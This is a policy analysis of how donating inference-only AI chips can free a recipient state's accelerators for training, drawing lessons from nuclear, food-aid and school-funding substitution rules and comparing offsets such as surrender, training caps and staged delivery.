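Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 20 percent rise in compute equals about six weeks of growth, and a 4 percent rise about nine days. State C could already carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, so 4 percent more compute spread across all its research would let it do little that it couldn't do before.

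The additional 20,000 accelerators would matter more if State C put them all into one run. If State C's final run uses a tenth of its training fleet, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, it uses 50,000 accelerators, and the additional 20,000 would make it 40 percent larger. At the same share, State B's final run would use 1,200 accelerators, and an additional 2,400 would triple it, which is equivalent to about eight months of growth at the frontier's pace.

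A small rise can also put a state over a legal limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposed agreements, which would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Two of the proposals would also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, rates 16 H100s at 15,824 trillion FLOP per second, or 989 trillion each, so the lower speed cap equals about 10,100 H100s. If the cap applied to State B's whole training fleet, the fleet would already exceed it. A state with 9,500 H100s in training would be within the cap, but a 7 percent increase would put it over.

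If the size of a training run is limited, a gift mainly changes how long the run takes. At 40 percent of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Using its whole training fleet, State C could reach 10^27 FLOP in 59 days without the gift and 56 days with it, so the limit would constrain it either way and the three days saved would hardly matter. State B would need 6.7 years without the gift and 5.6 years with it, which is longer than any developer would wait.

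The gift can matter for a state between those extremes. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take State B's whole training fleet 244 days, or 203 with the gift. If its developers would only start a run they could finish within seven months, because they expect better methods to overtake a longer one, the 20 percent rise in training compute makes this run worth starting.

The clearest case is a state that could not train at all before. With the 800 training equivalents from its redirected order, State A could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in about 145 days or reach the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in 37. It would still need researchers and data, but the accelerators would be a large part of the cost. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that training a national model on H100s would cost $8 million to $14 million in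 total. It finds that neither export rules nor electricity would prevent this, so the main constraint is money. A state that had bought accelerators to run a chatbot would already have covered much of that cost.

A recipient can also exceed a limit without moving any more accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so an agreement would have to lower its limits over time to keep covering them. State B's additional 2,400 accelerators might not put it over the limit in force when the chips arrive, but might put it over the lower limit in force three years later.

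## What earlier agreements did about released resources

Suppliers of other resources have faced the same problem. A country that receives uranium for its power stations can save its own for weapons, and a school district that receives federal money can spend less of its own. Governments have tried several rules to prevent this, and the results suggest how well a similar rule for chips might work.

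### Uranium for India

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so for about thirty years the United States and most other suppliers refused to sell it reactors or fuel. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen that trade. India would separate its civil reactors from its military ones and open the civil reactors to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Imported uranium would fuel only the inspected reactors.

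Critics objected that because India was short of uranium, imports would free its own supply for weapons. K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, saw this as an advantage. In December 2005 he recommended classifying as many power reactors as possible as civilian, so that they could run on imported uranium while India kept its own to make weapons-grade plutonium.

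Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, estimated how much uranium this would free.

| Domestic uranium, tonnes a year | 2006 | After 2014, with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mined | under 300 | 450–500 |
| Needed | 475 | 380 |
| Balance | short by at least 175 | surplus of 70–120 |

The later figures depend on India opening new mines. Imports would replace about 300 tonnes a year of domestic uranium, but only 70 to 120 tonnes of that would be surplus. The rest would relieve a shortage at the power reactors that India kept on the military side. Unmet demand for inference could absorb released accelerators in the same way.

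To turn the surplus into weapons material, India would have to run a power reactor differently. Weapons-grade plutonium forms when uranium fuel spends only a short time in the reactor. Operators normally draw about 7,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel, but for weapons-grade plutonium they would stop at about 1,000 and so use seven times as much fuel. A 220-megawatt reactor run entirely this way would need 222 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32, and would make about 200 kilograms of plutonium. India's surplus would fuel part of such a reactor, and Mian and colleagues expected that part to yield 60 to 100 kilograms a year. At 5 kilograms per weapon, that is enough for 12 to 20 weapons a year, compared with the six or seven that India could already make from its two dedicated reactors.

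An earlier draft, *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal*, gave a much larger total of 40 to 50 weapons a year. More than half of the increase came from a breeder reactor that India was building and had placed on the military side. Breeders can make more plutonium than they use. But Mian and colleagues note in the published version that India would have kept the breeder away from inspectors even without the deal. Its output was therefore not an effect of the imports. An analyst could make the same mistake with chips by counting every accelerator that a state moves to training after it is given inference-only chips, including those it would have moved anyway.

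Rajaraman, one of the four co-authors, later played down even the smaller figure. In *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (2008), he called the argument about freed uranium "not completely convincing". He estimated that the breeder and one of the dedicated reactors could raise India's output from 32 to 167 kilograms a year with very little uranium. He thought India was unlikely to want more than that, though he accepted that the deal made more possible.

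### Tellis's reply

In *Atoms for War*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Tellis (2006) argued that India already had enough uranium for any arsenal it might want. India's reasonably assured uranium reserves came to 54,636 tonnes, or 40,980 after losses in mining and processing. Its dedicated weapons reactors used 31 to 38 tonnes a year, compared with about 478 for its power reactors.

He then tested a much larger weapons programme, in which India used a quarter of the core of each of its eight military power reactors to make weapons-grade plutonium for the rest of the reactors' lives. Those reactors and the dedicated ones would need 20,903 to 30,212 tonnes of uranium and would produce enough plutonium for more than 2,000 weapons. Adding the fuel that Tellis's tables list for the reactors India had offered for inspection brings the total to about 26,400 to 35,700 tonnes, still within India's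 reserves. India would run out only if it devoted all eight reactors entirely to weapons, which Tellis considered far-fetched.

These figures are consistent with the table above because Mian and colleagues counted the uranium India's mines could deliver in a year, while Tellis counted what was in the ground. Tellis acknowledged that India had a temporary shortage, which he blamed on decisions in the early 1990s that had left it with too little mining and milling capacity. He expected India to fix this within several years with or without the deal. If he was right, imports meant India could expand its arsenal sooner, but they did not raise the eventual limit on its size. Similarly, giving inference chips to a state that could buy or make its own two years later might only speed up what it could eventually do anyway.

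Tellis also argued that India did not want to build faster. It was making only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, although its reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, had far more nominal capacity than this required. The unused capacity is weak evidence of restraint, because the two largest plants reportedly ran at very low rates, as Rajaraman notes. Tellis knew of such inefficiencies but thought they could not fully explain the low output, since India had stepped up production of other weapon components in the same years.

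His better evidence was the drawbacks of switching a power reactor to weapons-grade plutonium. At its normal refuelling rate, the reactor would lose about 85 percent of its electricity output, in a country with severe power shortages. Refuelling faster would avoid this loss but strain refuelling machines that already broke down often. Even under the quarter-core option, the machines would have to work about two and a half times as hard as usual. A low training yield would discourage a chip recipient in the same way.

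### A line between reactors, but no cap on weapons material

Six of the 22 power reactors that India was running or building were already under inspection or due to be. India agreed to place eight more under inspection in stages by 2014. It kept the other eight on the military side, along with its breeder programme and its uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing plants. It could also decide how to classify any reactor it built later.

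The line did reduce the plutonium available to the military side. According to Mian and colleagues, India's uninspected reactors would have made about 2,200 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year without the deal, and would make 1,250 with it. Reactor-grade plutonium is harder to use in a bomb than weapons-grade plutonium, but a capable state can use it.

The agreement did not limit how much weapons material India could make with its own uranium. Robert Einhorn of CSIS, a Washington think tank, complained that India had won "complete freedom to continue and expand production". Congress did not ask for a limit, but the Hyde Act, the 2006 law that allowed the trade, required the president to report every year on whether imported uranium had affected India's production of nuclear explosives.

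Critics argued that the NPT already set a limit, because it forbids the United States to help a country like India make nuclear weapons "in any way". Tellis replied that almost any trade frees some resource. Selling India oil, for example, would also reduce its need to burn uranium for electricity, and nobody thought that oil sales broke the treaty. He read the treaty as requiring inspection of the material supplied, but not covering the resources that material releases. A chip supplier that relied on a general promise not to assist dangerous training could expect the same reply. The agreement would have to mention the released accelerators to cover them.

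### What India's stockpile shows

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from some of its rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, this left decisions about nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments. The United States had led the negotiations, but other countries supplied the fuel. Outlook Business' *India aims to expand nuclear capacity* lists arrangements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and France, and a contract for nearly 22 million pounds of Canadian uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035. The contract averages about 940 tonnes of uranium a year, three times what Mian and colleagues expected India to import for its civil heavy-water reactors.

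The stockpile has grown slowly. Mian and colleagues estimated it at about 500 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in 2006. Twenty years later, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated about 730 kilograms, give or take 170, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). If India had made an extra 60 to 100 kilograms a year since 2014, that alone would have added 700 to 1,200 kilograms. The breeder, which India planned to finish in 2010, evidently did not bring the fivefold increase that Rajaraman predicted either.

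The estimates give no sign of a large diversion, but they are poor evidence that none took place. India does not publish its stocks, so outside analysts calculate them largely from the size of each reactor and assumptions about how it ran, as Rajaraman did. An analyst who assumes that a power reactor was making electricity will find no weapons-grade plutonium from it. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) did attribute a small part of India's weapons plutonium to power reactors. Even an exact total would not show how much India would have made without imports, since India might have opened mines sooner or let some power stations run short of fuel.

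The main lesson for chips is that what an agreement covers limits what inspectors can learn. Inspectors could confirm that imported uranium stayed in civil reactors without learning anything about the domestic uranium it replaced. Similarly, a supplier that checked only its own inference chips would not learn how the state used the compute they freed.

Uranium is a poor guide to timing, however. Once India burns a tonne for electricity, it can't use that tonne to make weapons-grade plutonium. A state that runs a chatbot on 6,000 accelerators for ten months can still use all 6,000 for training afterwards. But India can leave freed uranium in the ground for decades for later use, while a state can't save up accelerator-hours. A promise not to train on accelerators therefore has to last as long as the supplier is worried, but each month the state keeps it permanently prevents a month of training.

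### Normal imports in food aid

Food aid has a rule against substitution. If a country that usually buys wheat receives some free or at a reduced price, it can buy less and spend the money elsewhere. Wheat exporters then lose sales. In 1970 the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted the usual marketing requirement, under which the recipient promises to keep up its normal commercial imports in addition to the food aid. The goal is "additional consumption", which is consumption that would not have happened without the aid (FAO, 2000).

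The normal level is usually the average of the country's commercial imports over the previous five years. Negotiators can lower it, for example if the country is short of foreign currency. Before the aid is shipped, the supplier tells other exporters what requirement it proposes, and they have a fixed period to comment or object. Emergency relief is generally exempt. *Comments by Mr Wyatt Thompson* describes the requirement as essential to food aid agreements, with exceptions that depend on the type of aid.

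A country can meet the requirement and still use all of its aid to replace commercial imports. Suppose its commercial wheat imports over five years were 80,000, 90,000, 100,000, 110,000 and 120,000 tonnes, an average of 100,000, and it would have bought 130,000 the next year. If it receives 30,000 tonnes of aid, it can cut its purchases to 100,000, meet the requirement, and consume the same amount of wheat as it would have without the aid. The requirement works better for a country whose imports are steady, and it can be too strict for one whose own harvests are improving.

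Enforcement has been weak. FAO's principles are a code of conduct with no penalties, and the subcommittee that oversees them serves mainly as a forum for exporters' complaints. From the 1990s donors moved from cheap sales to governments towards emergency relief, so a growing share of food aid fell outside the requirement. Konandreas (2005), in *Multilateral mechanisms governing food aid*, argued for a stronger subcommittee to work alongside new trade rules. Its role shrank instead. *Role of the Consultative Sub-Committee on Surplus Disposal* (2014) describes FAO's review of what the subcommittee could still usefully do, and FAO reports that its commodities committee later decided the subcommittee should meet only when necessary. This record doesn't show how much wheat the requirement kept in trade while exporters took it seriously.

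A chip agreement could use the same basic idea by requiring a minimum level of serving on the recipient's existing accelerators, but it should not base that minimum on a five-year average. Suppose State B, the middle case in the estimates above, had doubled its inference fleet every year until it reached 8,000 accelerators. The yearly figures would be 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, which average 3,100. State B could then move 4,900 accelerators to training, most of the 6,000 that the gift could free, without breaking its promise.

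The food rule also had monitors already in place, which a chip rule would lack. Wheat exporters knew when their sales fell, customs offices recorded what crossed the border, and both could compare their figures with the promise. Switching an accelerator from running a chatbot to training a model sends nothing across a border and doesn't reduce any exporter's sales, so a rival state would have reason to complain but might never find out.

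### Federal money for American schools

American schools get most of their money from state and local taxes. Since 1965 a federal programme called Title I has added grants for districts with many poor children. A district that receives a grant can lower its own spending, which benefits local taxpayers instead of the children.

Congress has two main rules against this. Under "supplement, not supplant", added in 1970, federal money must add to state and local money, not replace it. For many years auditors checked individual purchases. If a district used its grant to pay a reading teacher it had paid from its own budget the year before, they presumed it had broken the rule. This encouraged districts to spend the money on separate, easily identified programmes, whether or not those were what the children most needed. In 2015 Congress changed the test. A district must now show that its method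 of dividing state and local money among its schools gives a Title I school as much as it would get if it were not in Title I.

The newer test covers only how a district divides its money among schools, so a district that cuts its contribution to every school by the same proportion can still pass. The second rule, maintenance of effort, requires state and local spending in a district, either in total or per pupil, to be at least 90 percent of the previous year's level. If spending falls further, the district can lose part of its grant in proportion to the shortfall, though the government can waive the penalty after a natural disaster or a sudden fall in revenue.

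A district's Title I grant is usually much smaller than the 10 percent cut in spending that the rule allows. Suppose a district spends $100 million of state and local money and receives $3 million from Title I. It could cut its own spending by the full $3 million and still be at 97 percent of its earlier level. Each year's spending is also compared only with the year before, so a district that cut its spending by a tenth three years in a row would comply each time and end up spending about 73 percent of what it spent at the start.

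In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004), Nora Gordon studied what happened when the 1990 census changed the size of school districts' federal grants. The formula used census counts of poor children, so many grants jumped at once for reasons unrelated to a district's latest budget. At first, state and local revenue hardly changed, so schools had more to spend. Within three years, local governments had cut their own contributions enough to offset a substantial part of the increase.

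In *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (2013), Elizabeth Cascio, Nora Gordon and Sarah Reber studied the start of Title I in the South. Each dollar of Title I money raised school spending by 46 cents in the average district, close to the effect of food benefits on grocery spending. Spending rose by nearly the full dollar in districts that had little scope to cut their own contribution, which are comparable to a state with a small transferable load.

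The two studies can't show how much the rules achieved. The supplement-not-supplant rule did not exist when the programme began, and by the 1990s it applied to every district, so there were no unregulated districts for comparison. Substitution might have been greater without the rule, but Gordon's results show that local governments offset a substantial part of the larger grants while it was in force.

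The margin that maintenance-of-effort rules allow would be a serious weakness in a chip agreement. State C, the largest of the three invented states, uses 500,000 accelerators for inference and receives a gift that can do the work of 50,000. If it had to keep only 90 percent of its inference fleet, it could move 50,000 accelerators to training, which is all that the gift could free. State B could move only 800. A margin for ordinary fluctuations therefore has to be small compared with the gift, and the agreement should measure it from a fixed starting point so that it can't grow from year to year.

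The older audit test works poorly for chips for a different reason. A state could use every donated chip for a new service, such as tutoring, and still move accelerators from its old chatbot to training by letting the chatbot get slower. Checking what the donated chips do would not reveal this.

Accelerators are easier to regulate than school budgets in one respect. Money from different sources mixes in a single account, and nobody can tell which dollar paid a teacher. Each accelerator has a serial number, so an agreement can name the machines that must stay on inference. But an operator can reassign accelerators much faster than a school district can adjust its budget. The districts Gordon studied took up to three years to adjust, while DeepSeek moved servers between serving users and research every night.

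## Choosing a commitment or cap

A supplier that expects its gift to increase the recipient's training can ask for an offset, which is a commitment or cap meant to cancel the increase. State B, the middle of the three invented states, is a useful test because it has a lot of inference work, but less than the gift could handle. It owns 20,000 accelerators, with 12,000 in training and 8,000 on inference. The given chips can do the work of 10,000 accelerators, but they can take over the work of only 6,000 of the 8,000 on inference.

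The table shows where each offset would leave State B if it kept its promise and added no accelerators of its own. Unless something stops it, the state moves 3,000 accelerators to training at a yield of 0.8, as in the earlier estimates.

| Terms of the gift | Accelerators kept | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Gift with no offset | 20,000 | 14,400 | 15,000 |
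| Surrender 3,000 accelerators | 17,000 | 12,000 to 14,400 | 12,000 to 15,000 |
| Surrender 6,000 accelerators | 14,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Cap training at 12,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Keep 8,000 existing accelerators on serving | 20,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Use the gift only for new services | 20,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Remote access with no other terms | 20,000 | 14,400 | 15,000 |
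| First tenth of a staged delivery | 20,000 | 12,240 | 8,700 |

### Surrendering or sealing accelerators

The supplier could treat the gift as a trade-in and ask for 3,000 accelerators, the number it expects the state to move to training. This works only if the state hands over the accelerators it would have moved and keeps the rest on inference. The state could instead hand over 3,000 that it would have kept on inference, and still move another 3,000 to training. Training would then rise to 14,400, just as it would with no offset. The whole reduction would fall on the state's users, who would get 12,000 accelerators' worth of inference instead of 15,000.

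State B would probably not go that far. Without an offset, it would move three accelerators for every ten that the gift was worth. After surrendering 3,000, it would gain only 7,000 from the deal, so at the same rate it would move 2,100. Training would then rise by 1,680 instead of 2,400, so the surrender would prevent less than a third of the increase.

Surrendering 6,000 accelerators, the full release ceiling, is much safer. State B would have 2,000 accelerators left on inference, all doing work that the given chips can't do, so it could not move any of them to training without cutting a service. Training would stay at 12,000, and inference would still rise from 8,000 to 12,000. The supplier can also set the surrender at the ceiling without guessing how much the state wants to train, which is the hardest part to estimate.

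The cost to the state is considerable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 6,000 new H100s would cost nearly $190 million, though used ones would be worth less.

Full surrender makes sense only when the gift is larger than the transferable load. A state with more inference work than the donated chips can handle would gain no inference capacity from the exchange. State C, for example, would have to surrender 50,000 accelerators for chips that do the same amount of inference work, so it would have no reason to accept.

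The state would also want to hand over its worst hardware. If some of its inference accelerators are old and slow, it will give those up and move the newer ones to training. The agreement should therefore list the accelerators by serial number, and someone should test them before they count. Under the American rule on H200 exports, described below, an independent laboratory similarly tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. A state could also report working chips as broken and keep using them, so the MIRI draft counts every broken or retired chip as working until officials certify its destruction.

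A state gives up less by sealing its accelerators than by surrendering them, because they stay in the country, switched off, and the state can use them again if the deal ends. The MIRI draft would require states to switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. But a state that broke the seals on 6,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a single training run in about five days, so sealing depends on the supplier's ability to notice and respond quickly.

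A milder version would leave the accelerators running but slow the links between them. The MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict those links so that chips could run models but not train large ones. This would lower the training yield, but not to zero, because small experiments and methods like DiLoCo can work over slow links.

### Limiting what the state owns or rents

Surrendering chips achieves little if the state can replace them. At the August 2025 price of $1.30 per chip per hour, renting 6,000 H100s for a year costs about $68 million. State B would then have 20,000 general-purpose accelerators again, and it could use 18,000 of them for training because the inference-only chips it was given would be running most of its services.

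Some of these additions might have happened without the gift, and those aren't part of the substitution effect. But an outsider can't easily tell replacement from ordinary growth. Surrendering accelerators also gives the state a new reason to buy more, and money to do it with if the supplier pays for the ones it takes.

A surrender agreement therefore needs a cap on the general-purpose accelerators that the state owns or rents. The cap must equal the present fleet minus the release ceiling. For State B, that is 20,000 minus 6,000, or 14,000, so the state would surrender 6,000 accelerators and add none. A cap of 20,000 would not prevent substitution, because State B could still move 6,000 accelerators off inference. State A has no accelerators to surrender, but a limit on purchases would cover the 2,000 H100s it has on order.

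A cap is harder to set when the state's fleet is growing. Suppose State B would have doubled its whole fleet to 40,000 within a year, with 24,000 in training, 16,000 on inference and a transferable load of 12,000. A cap fixed at 14,000 would restrict State B far more than is needed to offset the gift. If negotiators instead subtract the new release ceiling of 10,000 from the planned fleet, the cap is 30,000. State B could keep 24,000 in training, but its total inference capacity would be no greater than without the gift. If they subtract only the original 6,000, the cap is 34,000, and the state could train on 28,000 accelerators without serving its users any worse. A cap based on planned growth also depends on the state's forecast of its own purchases, which it has reason to exaggerate.

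A cap also has to cover accelerators held abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, already considers more than a chip's location. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) told exporters that its licence requirement applies when the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China or another listed country. Without a similar provision, a State B company could place 6,000 new accelerators with a subsidiary in a neighbouring country and train on them there.

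The given chips may need to count toward the cap too. A gift of about 8,300 H20s would have the raw arithmetic capacity of roughly 1,240 H100s, and a cap that ignored them would leave the state free to train on them directly. The MIRI draft counts memory as well as arithmetic. It would allow a group of chips outside monitored sites only if the group exceeded neither the arithmetic capacity nor the memory of 16 H100s. Fourteen H20s would exceed the memory limit, although it would take more than a hundred to exceed the arithmetic limit. Almost any useful gift would therefore have to sit in a monitored facility.

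### The November 2026 rule on rentals

For years, American export controls did not restrict most chip rentals. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent one in a third country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such access "a path of least resistance" for buyers trying to get around shipment limits.

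BIS narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The owner or operator also needs a licence if the data centre starts doing so after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days to get one.

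Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use for chip speed. The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 15,824 of these units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. That many H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work as one system. An agreement with State B that copied it would have a serious gap, because the state could rent 750 H100s from each of eight unconnected data centres and have 6,000 without crossing the threshold at any of them. The chips would be poorly suited to one large training run, but most research doesn't need one. The agreement should instead limit the total compute that the state and its companies rent from all providers.

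The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a threat to national security. Even if the systems themselves are less of a threat, a company could move its recommender work to rented chips abroad and use the accelerators this frees at home for training. A large internet company may be able to free a great many accelerators this way.

Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This limits each company's dependence on Chinese customers more than it limits the amount of compute those customers can rent. A cloud company with $100 million in revenue could earn $49 million of it from China, and could double that if it also doubled its business elsewhere.

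### Limiting the size of the gift

A supplier can also offset substitution by giving less, which is in effect what Heim recommended for the H20. If State B moves three accelerators to training for every ten it gains, at a yield of 0.8, each accelerator's worth of chips it receives adds 0.24 training equivalents. To keep the expected rise below 5 percent, or 600 training equivalents, the supplier could give no more than 2,500 accelerators' worth. To be sure of staying below 5 percent even if the state moved every accelerator it could, the supplier could give no more than 750. That is less than a tenth of the original gift, but nobody would have to inspect the state's existing fleet.

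The United States limited the volume of H200 sales to China in its January 2026 policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (CNAS, 2026) estimates how many chips this would let China buy. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and if 85 percent went to American customers, China could buy half as many as those customers did, or 850,000. Including the AMD chip that the policy also favours, the total is about 890,000 H200 equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. If the government approved every chip that the rule newly allows, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

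The American limit depends on how many chips Americans have bought, not on how much inference China already does or how many accelerators the imports could free. A chip that sells well in America therefore has a high cap, even if China could use every imported chip to free accelerators for training. A limit meant to offset substitution should start from the recipient's fleet, as in the State B calculation.

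CNAS also doubts that the government can enforce the conditions. Companies in China can pass chips to one another or rent them out, and the rule relies on Chinese companies to screen and report their own customers. Exporters must promise that sales to China won't reduce American supply, although the head of TSMC, which makes the chips, had said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. The administration can also change the rule or approve exports above the cap. Under a treaty, both the supplier and the state receiving the chips would need a firmer limit.

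### Capping training

A cap on training limits only what the supplier is worried about. If State B agrees to train on no more than 12,000 accelerators, it can keep all 20,000 and use the gift entirely for inference. Its inference capacity would then rise from 8,000 to 18,000 accelerators' worth, compared with 12,000 under full surrender. State B should therefore much prefer the training cap, but the supplier should agree to it only if someone can check how the accelerators are used.

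The cap has to apply to total training, not just to the size of each run. Under the MIRI draft's limit on single runs, State B's training fleet could still complete about 150 of the largest permitted runs in a year, and about 180 with the gift. The draft also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so the inspectors could refuse the additional runs. An agreement without such a system needs a cap on the whole fleet's total training.

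That number could be a count of accelerators or a monthly total of accelerator-hours. For State B, 12,000 accelerators running continuously come to about 8.8 million hours a month. Counting hours would let the state train on its serving accelerators at night, as DeepSeek did, and on fewer accelerators by day. A count of accelerators taken during the day would miss the night-time training. If the 8,000 accelerators on inference were free for a third of the time, the state could gain the equivalent of almost 2,700 more for training, a larger gain than the offset was meant to prevent. The negotiators should base the monthly total on the hours State B actually spent on training before the gift, because a fleet of 12,000 may have been idle for part of the month.

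An agreement also needs a broad definition of training. Suppose State B uses 2,000 of its 12,000 training accelerators to generate trial answers for reinforcement learning. If the cap covers only general-purpose accelerators, the state can move that work to the given chips and use the 2,000 to update weights, doing more training with the same 12,000 accelerators. The MIRI draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, pre-training and fine-tuning. An agreement based on it should state that generating trial answers counts as training on any chip.

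A fixed cap would become more restrictive as the state bought more accelerators. The cap could instead limit the share of accelerators used for training, which is 60 percent for State B. If State B bought 5,000 more, it could train on 3,000 of them. This would be close to what it might have done without the gift, and it would not have to forecast its purchases. But a share can be too generous. If growing demand would have forced State B to move 2,000 accelerators from training to serving, a cap that lets it keep training on 12,000 gives it 2,000 more for training than it would have had without the gift.

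The most serious weakness is that the state keeps the accelerators and could use them for training if it breaks the agreement. At a yield of 0.8, moving all 6,000 to training would reduce the time for a 10^26 FLOP run from 244 days to 174. Without the gift, State B could have done this only by shutting down most of its AI services. With the given chips running those services, its users might not notice the move. Surrendering the accelerators removes this option, so a supplier that doubts the agreement will last has a reason to prefer surrender.

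### Keeping existing accelerators on serving

A commitment to a minimum level of serving achieves the same result as a training cap, but requires less access to the state's research. State B promises to keep 8,000 of its existing accelerators serving users, in addition to the chips it is given. An inspector has to monitor those 8,000 but not the training clusters. The state must also agree not to add accelerators beyond its normal growth.

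The minimum should cover all 8,000 accelerators, even though the given chips can take over the work of only 6,000. If the agreement named only those 6,000, the state could move chatbots from 2,000 of them to the given chips, then use those 2,000 for the work that the given chips can't do. This would free the 2,000 unnamed accelerators that had been doing that work. Training on them at a yield of 0.8 would add 1,600 training equivalents without breaking the agreement.

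Here too, serving has to mean work for users, because a state could otherwise keep the named accelerators busy generating text to train its next model. The state could also leave them nearly idle, which would not add to training but would waste electricity and hardware. It might reasonably ask why it has to keep H100s switched on for a service that no longer needs them.

Better software makes this problem worse. If State B's engineers find a way to serve twice as many users with each accelerator, they could move 4,000 to training even without a gift. A minimum of 8,000 accelerators would block this gain, which had nothing to do with the gift. The agreement could set the minimum in tokens instead, but then the state could use any efficiency gain to free accelerators, even if it would have used that gain to serve more people had it not received the gift. Reviewing the minimum once a year is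 probably the best compromise. The earlier rules on food aid and school funding show why the minimum should not depend on a long average or allow a large margin.

### Giving chips only for new work

The supplier could avoid the problem by limiting the gift to services that the state does not yet offer, such as transcribing doctors' notes. All 10,000 accelerators' worth of compute could in principle go to such services, and the state would not have to give up hardware or limit its training.

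The size of the gift should match what the new services need. If a transcription service needs 2,000 accelerators and the supplier sends 10,000, the other 8,000 could easily end up running the state's existing chatbot. Chips with one model built into their circuits would be harder to divert this way, unless the chatbot could use the same model.

New services can still take users from old ones. If a new tutoring service draws away a quarter of the use on State B's 6,000 transferable accelerators, it frees 1,500 of them. Moving half of these to training at a yield of 0.8 would add 600 training equivalents, or 5 percent, but the supplier would see only that its own chips were being used as intended.

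The restriction also weakens with time. The state might have started a service that is new in 2027 on its own accelerators in 2028. From then on, the gift frees those accelerators for training. A supplier can ask for the state's plans, but a government that wants the chips has reason to leave the service out of them. The restriction also has a drawback for the state, which may need help with its existing chatbot more than it needs a new service. This offset works best for State A and other recipients with little existing AI, where most useful services would be new.

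### Renting instead of giving

Heim also argues for renting compute instead of selling chips. A supplier that keeps the chips can see who is using them and cut off access, whereas it can't easily recover a chip it has sold. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the treaty draft, likewise proposes offering other states access to the members' computing clusters as a reason to join.

Renting does not remove the substitution effect. State B could move its chatbots to the supplier's data centre and train on the same 3,000 accelerators at home, which would add the same 2,400 training equivalents. The same formula applies, but G is now the amount of inference the supplier makes available, measured in accelerators. The supplier does not need inference-only chips. If it controls what runs on its hardware, it can provide inference on H100s and refuse training jobs.

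If State B rents the compute, the supplier can cut off access later. If that happens after State B has moved 3,000 of its own accelerators to training, only 5,000 remain on inference for services that used to need 8,000. The state then has to move the 3,000 back or let its services get worse. The more of its own accelerators it has freed by renting, the more it loses. If the supplied chips were in its own territory, it would lose nothing until they needed parts or support.

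The supplier is also more likely to notice if State B moves its existing chatbot into the supplier's data centre, and can then ask what is running on the accelerators that used to serve it. It has to ask quickly, because the additional 2,400 training equivalents could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about twelve days, and cutting off access afterwards would not undo the training.

Renting chips from one supplier under conditions is quite different from being able to rent from anyone, so remote access under an agreement needs the same limit on outside rentals as surrender does. The MIRI draft would initially let states outside the treaty rent chips in member states, because inspectors would monitor those chips, but it suggests that members could ban this if necessary.

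For the recipient, renting means sending its citizens' questions abroad and relying on a foreign network connection. Some services, such as those for the police or the army, would probably have to stay in the country. The supplier has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff for as long as the arrangement lasts, so renting costs it more than a single shipment of chips.

### Delivery in stages

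Staged delivery limits how much training compute a recipient can add before the supplier finds out. If State B receives a tenth of the gift, the supplier would expect it to move 300 accelerators to training and add 240 training equivalents, or 2 percent. Even if State B moved all 1,000 accelerators that the first delivery could free, its training compute would rise by less than 7 percent. The supplier can then check the records before deciding whether to send more.

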